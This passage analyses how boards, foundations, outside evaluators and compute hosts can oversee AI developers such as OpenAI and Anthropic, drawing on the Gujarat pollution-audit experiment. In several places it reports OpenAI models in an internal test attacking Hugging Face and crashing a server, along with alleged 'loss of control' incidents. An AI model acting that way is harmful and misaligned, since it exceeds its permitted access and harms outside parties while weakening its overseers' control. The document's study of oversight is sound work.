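Developers could make such promises easier to verify without giving up any control. OpenAI could report how many chip-hours it spends each quarter on a defined list of safety projects and let an auditor check the records. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its published safety goals. Outsiders would then know when a company had fallen short, but they would still need a way to make it comply.

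## Boards and foundations with power over AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second body that appoints directors to the company's board. The board can dismiss the chief executive, so such a body could restrain managers who break their promises. Whether it does depends on what it can find out, and on whether staff and investors would accept its decisions.

### Formal and real authority

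A board may have the legal right to decide and still approve nearly everything its managers propose. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole called the legal right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worth doing. If the superior learns enough, it picks the project it likes best. Otherwise it accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly could turn out very badly.

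Suppose a board's favourite project is worth 10 to it, and the manager's favourite is worth 6 to the board on average. The board has a 0.2 chance of learning enough to choose for itself. If it doesn't, it relies on the manager, who has a 0.9 chance of finding a project. The board's average gain is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 6, or about 6.3. If the board doubled its own chance to 0.4, the manager would expect to be overruled more often and might not search as hard. If his chance of finding a project then fell to 0.4, the board's average gain would fall to about 5.4.

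A board may therefore do better by leaving real authority with its managers. This makes sense when the main risk is missing an opportunity, but less sense when a manager's favourite project could harm people outside the company. Aghion and Tirole also argued that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or a decision is urgent. Both conditions are likely when part-time directors review an AI model that a competitor is about to match.

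### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary that raised money from investors, who had no vote on the board's membership. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its compute, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

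OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the data centres to run it, so staff could have continued their work there. The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for his return.

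On 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back under a new board. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on.

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, but other people controlled the labour, capital and compute that the company needed. If the directors had refused to reinstate him, they might have been left in charge of a company with few employees. The English Parliament, by contrast, could not dismiss a minister, but it forced ministers out by refusing the king money.

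The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. The directors also said very little publicly about their reasons. Staff might have supported a board that showed them evidence of a specific danger, especially if it had asked only for a delay.

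### What the attorneys general secured in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take control of the business away from its nonprofit, which would have pursued charitable projects instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After months of negotiation, OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept some control over it.

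Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only OpenAI's foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders. On other matters, they may weigh profit against the mission.

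Shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, this takes a two-thirds vote, and the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the common shares at the time. If every share counted equally and the foundation voted against a removal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it. The foundation would also choose the replacement, so investors could not easily install a director of their own.

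The larger weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation was also a director of the company except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Directors who came to care mainly about the company would have to remove themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore lists a requirement that, within a year, the foundation have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. Directors who sit on both must also attend annual training on their duties to each.

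The attorneys general can do more about a breach than the public can about a company's voluntary pledge. Under the California memorandum, a court in San Francisco resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. But the memorandum sets no fixed penalty for a breach and does not expressly let the attorney general forbid these changes.

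Unlike Chad, which rewrote its oil law on its own, OpenAI cannot rewrite these terms alone. But the foundation could give up much of its own power, because its right to appoint directors depends on a special class of shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to keep them. OpenAI could also ask for easier terms, and one critic told Fortune (2026) that this would not surprise him if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

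### Releases, training and compute

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was a member until he left later that year. By the time of the restructuring, the committee could require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the release was permissible under the company's own risk thresholds. The settlement preserved that authority.

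It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. The California Attorney General secured a right for the committee to approve company actions relating to safety and security processes for "model development and deployment". Development normally includes training, so the committee could argue that a dangerous run needs its approval. But neither the memorandum nor the Delaware announcement mentions training runs, and the strongest measure either names is halting a release. A board resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the foundation and the company set out the committee's powers more fully. OpenAI has published neither, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue.

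The published terms give the committee no power over budgets or compute. The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell major assets, change its mission or create new shares that carry votes for directors, but not to set an annual budget, take out a loan or rent a data centre. The committee could try to treat a spending decision as a safety matter, for example if managers withheld chips promised to safety researchers. But it would be relying on a disputed reading of its powers, and the managers would still control the chips.

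The foundation does have one claim on the company's resources. The company must provide, for free, the staff, AI models and other support that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this right to get engineers and compute for its own tests. Those tests would help it learn which releases to stop, which would give it more real authority, but it still couldn't decide what the company trains.

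A veto over releases also comes after the company has spent the money on training, so the committee faces the same pressure as a funder asked to stop a nearly finished project. The veto cannot prevent harm that a model causes before release, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models running in an internal test.

### The committee in practice

Shortly after the settlement, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it had ever done so (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

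This testimony is the best evidence that the committee has some real authority, since managers accepted delays they presumably didn't want. Kolter did not reveal which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what the committee had found. The delays may have lasted only a few days, which a company can easily accept, so the testimony doesn't show what would happen if the committee blocked an important model for months.

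In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI was keeping 20 of its commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially noncompliant:

- the duty to consider only the mission on safety and security
- the duty to give the foundation enough staff and resources
- the requirement for a majority of independent directors

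The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

The concern about safety decisions rests mainly on the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack followed that weekend. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. If nobody did, the committee could not have used any power it had over testing, and the staff running the evaluation decided in practice whether it continued.

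Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The committee's members were all part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked whether the foundation had safety researchers, so he may not have meant to deny its oversight role.

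One risk in the dispute over independent directors is that the company's board decides which of its own members count as independent. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, so the company met the requirement if independence is defined narrowly as not being an employee.

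The assessment comes from critics of the restructuring, who base much of their case for poor oversight on a lack of published information. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. But Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his views, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report.

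OpenAI did strengthen the committee that month by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher and former employee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining the nonprofit board, and if he stays off the company's board, his appointment also satisfies the requirement for a second separate director, which was due in late October.

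The foundation's finances may discourage caution. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a release that raised the company's value by 1 per cent would add about $2 billion to its holding. It will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain warned could bias the committee towards speed. Yet the foundation would bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous AI model. In the earlier model of a custodian, this combination of large gains and a small share of the harm leads to too many approvals. The duty to consider only the mission is meant to correct this, but courts can't easily verify what directors considered.

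### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no foundation owns a large part of it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees who had no financial interest in the company and would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its board. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

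Unlike OpenAI's foundation, the trustees do not become richer when a model sells well, which removes one reason to approve a dangerous release. They also lose little money if they neglect the job, so the arrangement depends on their commitment to doing it well.

The trust has not always held the majority of board seats it is entitled to fill. According to a LessWrong user's account from early October 2026 (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*), the trust could fill four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but one of the four was vacant. Its directors held three of the six occupied seats, so they had no majority, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the vacancy.

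Later that month Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust will continue to elect and remove a majority of directors but will have no vote on other shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so investors that supply compute gain little say through them.

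The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, although it could elect directors who would. Its share also does not let it block a release, reject a budget or cancel a compute contract. The trust only advises on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it can request outside reviews, which may help it decide when to replace a director.

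Directors elected by the trust also have a broader duty than OpenAI's directors have on safety matters. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects, so a director could consider profit when deciding whether to release a risky model. The board has a safety and risk committee, and both of its current members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominations and governance committee.

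Shareholders may be able to override the trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. One argument for this is that the design was experimental and trustees who choose their own successors might use their power badly. But AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to loops, the trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, so outsiders could not check how the override worked.

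The share offering changes who might overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. If he is right, outside investors could not remove the trust's restraint on their own. The managers it restrains would hold much of the power to remove it, though they would still need the employees' support. Employees might defend the trust if it was trying to stop something dangerous, but OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

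The table shows who controls the main decisions at each company, using Anthropic's planned structure after the share offering.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The foundation, whose directors mostly sit on the company's board too | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' votes decide the rest |
| Removing directors | The foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders up to a yearly limit | The trust can remove the directors it elects |
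| Releasing a model | Managers, but the foundation's safety committee can halt a release | Managers and the board |
| Starting or stopping a training run | Managers and the company's board. The committee's power is unclear | Managers and the board |
| Spending money | Managers and the company's board. The foundation must approve sales of major assets | Managers and the board |
| Obtaining and allocating compute | Managers and the company's board, within their contracts with suppliers | Managers and the board, within their contracts with suppliers |

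## Who pays the evaluators

A foundation or trust that oversees an AI company needs to know what the company's models can do, but it gets much of its information from the managers it is supposed to restrain. An *evaluator*, an outside organization that tests a developer's models or safety practices, could tell the overseer more. But evaluators need money and access to the models, and a developer that supplies both can rehire lenient evaluators and replace strict ones.

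Someone other than the developer could therefore control an evaluator's fee. The best evidence on the effects of transferring control of an inspector's fee comes from factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that might pollute a lot. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

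*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports and close a plant that filed no report.

The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. A plant that only wanted a passing report had no reason to pay for them, and an auditor known for leniency could expect more business.

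### Moving the fee

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
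3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers secretly re-checked some of these plants too, to compare what auditors reported under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

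Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors seemed to be inventing readings just below the limit, which would pass without looking suspiciously good. The table gives the percentage of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
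|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73 | 19 |
| New system | 39 | 14 |

Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned to under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

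About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

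The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained above the limit. Truthful audits changed what plants did because the regulator was willing to punish the worst offenders, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

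### Was it the money?

Every plant in the new system got all four parts of the package, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing who paid. Testing every combination of the parts would have split the plants into sixteen groups of about 30, too few per group to measure most of the effects.

The parts also depend on one another. Suppose an auditor would lose a client worth 10 by reporting honestly. If re-checks catch one false report in five, the penalty has to be at least 50 to keep the auditor honest. When somebody else assigns and pays the auditor, it no longer loses the client by reporting honestly, so a much smaller penalty is enough. But without re-checks, the auditor could take the fixed fee, skip the measurements and perhaps accept a bribe as well.

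The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the result. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more than under the old system, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper measurements cost an extra 26,000. An auditor that cared only about immediate profit would have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

Some separate evidence suggests that rewarding accuracy matters in addition to taking the fee away from the plant. Reported pollution at the assigned plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers introduced the bonus for all the assigned auditors at once and had to estimate how their reports would otherwise have changed.

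Reforms elsewhere have usually let companies keep choosing their own auditors. In 2008 American credit-rating agencies agreed to collect payment before giving a rating, so a borrower could no longer refuse to pay for a bad one, but it could still choose a more lenient agency next time. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

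In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for these evaluators, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

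On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research is looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and correct training.

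The agreements offer more than outside testers usually get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. But the assessors have less access than employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected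 to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding. Mowshowitz's conclusion is a fair reading of the published terms, although they cover only a first phase and OpenAI could still widen them.

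Apollo's agreement shows most clearly who controls publication. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not know how serious it was.

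### Money and access

According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers. OpenAI therefore can't punish METR for a critical report by cutting its budget.

Other evaluators may accept payment. OpenAI has published the confidentiality and publication terms it uses for outside testers. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates these testers with money or subsidised compute, and payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. This rule protects the current fee, but an evaluator can still worry about the next contract, as Gujarat's auditors presumably did.

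Goodfire's position is closer to a contractor's. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the developer has more at stake than a fee. Goodfire's findings may still help OpenAI make safer models, but outsiders should give them less weight as an independent check.

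An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access, and the developer can limit what the evaluator finds by limiting its time, data or compute. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI first gave their three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The researchers had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose analysis one of them described as often wrong or missing key details. METR's embedded assessment is also narrower than the one it had proposed in October.

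Personal ties can also create conflicts of interest. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. Many people who know how to evaluate advanced models have worked at the companies that build them or know people who work there, so excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may be more practical than exclusion.

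### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason.

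Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

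OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter covered, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not specify what the three had done.

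The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported that the researchers were suspected of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A company can have good reasons to forbid this even when the recipient is trustworthy, since the details of an advanced model would be valuable to thieves and competitors. The public evidence does not show which account is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later.

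The dispute exposes a weakness that changing the evaluator's funding would not fix. Evaluators depend on the developer's employees to tell them where to look, and the developer pays those employees. Employees who do not know which conversations might cost them their jobs are safest saying little. A list of approved contacts, like the one in Apollo's agreement, makes this clearer for the people on it. But if an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, so someone who wants to report a manager's mistake may decide not to try.

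### Four ways to pay

AI evaluators could receive their money from the developer, from donors, from a compulsory levy on the industry or from the state.

| Source of money | Who could withhold the money | Who could withhold access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract | The developer |
| Donors | The donors | The developer |
| A levy on developers | The body that runs the pool, or the legislature that sets the levy | The developer, unless the law requires access |
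| The state | The legislature and senior officials | The developer, unless the law requires access |

A developer can afford to pay for its own evaluation and can easily fund it quickly, but this recreates the old system in Gujarat, where industrial plants paid their own auditors. Funding from donors removes that conflict of interest, but donors may lose interest or have strong views of their own. Curi reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. A donor whose wealth was in a developer's shares would also have some of the same conflict as the developer.

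A levy on developers comes closest to Gujarat's central pool. If developers together spent $20 billion a year on compute, a levy of 0.1% on that spending would raise $20 million, twice the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre. No developer could reduce its bill by complaining about a harsh report. Developers could still lobby together for a smaller levy or friendlier pool managers, so the managers would need some protection from them.

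A government can pay for evaluations out of taxes and can use classified information about threats. But officials can keep the results from the public, as they did with the US testing centre's assessments. If the state pays instead of the developer, the pressure on the evaluator comes from the government, and it may be weaker or stronger depending on what the government wants.

A law can make audits compulsory without making them independent, as happened under the old system in Gujarat. As legislators in Illinois and California consider audits of AI developers, the important provisions will be those that decide who selects the auditor, who sets and pays the fee, and whether the developer must give the auditor access to its systems.

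### What AI evaluation could borrow

The central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy. A fixed fee would be harder to set, because no standard AI evaluation exists. An assessment might take a weekend or four months, and nobody knows in advance how much compute it will need. The pool could instead pay for staff time and compute at agreed rates, regardless of what the evaluator finds.

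Random assignment worked in Gujarat because dozens of audit firms could do roughly the same job. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they specialise in different problems. They also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in understanding a client. For AI, it is essential that the developer not choose its own evaluator. An outside body could choose from a short list of qualified evaluators and rotate them every few years.

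Some AI tests would be easier to re-check than pollution measurements. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model, and a second team can repeat the first team's test on it. Repeating the test would catch invented results, but it would be less useful for open-ended questions, such as whether a model would deceive its developers, because two competent teams might miss the same problem or disagree about what they saw. Paying a bonus for accuracy would then be difficult, since nobody would know the right answer.

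One possible solution, from a theoretical paper by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite, is for the person in charge to randomly change something and check whether the inspector reports it. The body running the pool could have a developer hide a known flaw in a copy of a model, then check whether the evaluator finds it. Evaluators that missed too many planted flaws would lose assignments. But an evaluator that is good at finding planted flaws might still miss flaws that arise by accident.

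About 30 per cent of the plants in Gujarat submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change this. Some probably thought the rules did not apply to them, while others risked a penalty. AI developers can also decline an evaluation or restrict its scope, usually with no legal penalty, so even an evaluator with secure funding may not get access to the model.

Most AI evaluators also lack the regulator's power to punish. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, but METR and Apollo can only publish their findings, within the terms they agreed to. A government may act on those findings. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents that included the Hugging Face attack, but a lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years.

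## Who can withhold compute

A custodian of a developer's compute might be able to stop the developer from training a dangerous model, whereas an evaluator can only report the danger. Developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once. Cloud companies, the people who set rules built into the chips, and governments could each try to withhold those chips.

### How compute differs from money

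A developer that lost a large block of compute would struggle to replace it. Only a few companies design the chips, the buildings that house them use huge amounts of electricity, and few hosts can rent out enough chips for the largest training runs. Funding can be easier to replace, as it was when Congress cut off the Contras and the Reagan administration found other donors.

Compute is also easier to measure than the purpose of a payment. An auditor can count how many chips ran and for how long, or estimate how many calculations they performed. OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge was hard to check because the company never defined the share and it kept the records itself, not because chip-hours are hard to count.

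A funder who withholds money can still spend it later, but a host can't sell an hour of compute once it has gone unused. Suppose a host turns away a customer who wanted 10,000 chips at $3 each an hour. The host loses $720,000 a day, or $7.2 million if it takes ten days to find another customer. Refusing is therefore expensive for the host unless other customers are waiting. The developer loses time that it can't recover if it is approved later, while its rivals keep working.

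The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, test a model's safety, or train it to attack computer networks. Switching them off stops all of these, so a custodian that wants to stop only the dangerous work has to know what the chips are doing.

### What a cloud company can see and stop

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It compares cloud companies to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them, and to banks, which must keep records and block illicit payments. A cloud company could protect models from theft, record who uses how much compute, check what developers tell the government, and cut off developers that break the rules.

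A host already knows whom it bills and has basic technical data on how they use the hardware. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to measure how much compute a job has used and to tell whether the job is large-scale training or *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer requests. But without access to the customer's code and data, the host cannot find out what data a model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test.

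A host could therefore enforce a licence requirement for training runs above a certain size, but not a ban on training a model to deceive people. It could measure the compute used by a project that a developer calls safety research, but it couldn't check whether that description is true.

Reinforcement learning has made even the size rule harder to apply. During this training, a model produces many answers and learns from the results. Producing those answers can look much like serving customers.

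The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, described several newer ways to check what chips are doing. Power-meter readings could indicate the type of work a data centre is doing, or an inspector could re-run a small sample of the computation to check it against the developer's account. A trusted AI system could also read confidential records, report only whether the developer had broken the rules, and then erase its memory. IFP considers none of these technologies mature and optimistically estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

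A developer could also divide its work between hosts. If each host must report any run above 100 units of compute, a developer that needs 120 could use 60 from each of two hosts, and neither would report it. Training across distant data centres is slower and more complicated, but a government would still need to combine the hosts' records to detect a split run. The developer might instead move to a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues thought the scheme would need international support.

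The legal basis for the scheme is weaker than it was in 2024. Heim and colleagues used an executive order by President Joe Biden as their example. Under the order, the government was to require American hosts to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export law may not stop a foreign developer from renting American chips that it could not lawfully buy. The US Commerce Department has advised since 2009 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In June 2026 Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access.

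A host with no legal duty to refuse compute has to rely on its contract for the right to do so. If it has agreed to supply chips for five years, it may owe damages for stopping because it objects to one of the customer's experiments.

### Hosts that own part of the developer

Some hosts would also lose money on their investments if they refused compute. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplied it with compute, and Amazon and Google have done the same for Anthropic. As in the model of the king's wars, a custodian approves too much if its share of the gains exceeds its share of the costs.

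Suppose a training run would earn the developer's owners 30 on average but cause everyone else 50 in expected harm. The host makes 2 by renting out the chips. If it owns no shares in the developer, it will refuse only if it bears more than 4 per cent of the harm, perhaps through lawsuits or lost customers. If it owns a quarter of the developer, it gains 9.5 from the run and will refuse only if it bears more than 19 per cent. The shares would lose value if a disaster ruined the developer, but the host can lose no more on them than they are worth.

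Owning shares in the developer makes a host less likely to block a competitor's harmless work, which matters when the host builds its own AI models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do. Suppose another run is harmless and would also earn the developer 30, but would cost the host 5 in lost sales of its own models. A host with no shares would lose 3 overall by supplying the compute, so it might refuse and claim to be worried about safety. A host with a quarter of the shares would gain 4.5 and agree. However, the shares also discourage the host from blocking dangerous work.

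There is little evidence of how a host would behave in a dispute over safety. In November 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped the managers against the board, but the board had not asked Microsoft to withhold compute.

Google and Meta run their own data centres, so the host and the actor are the same company. Heim and colleagues argued that the rules should cover compute that a company supplies to itself, because a developer could otherwise avoid them by building a data centre instead of renting compute. An outside auditor could check such a company's records. But if the audit found a forbidden training run, the managers who ordered it would still control the chips, and a government would have to force them to stop.

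### Rules built into the chips

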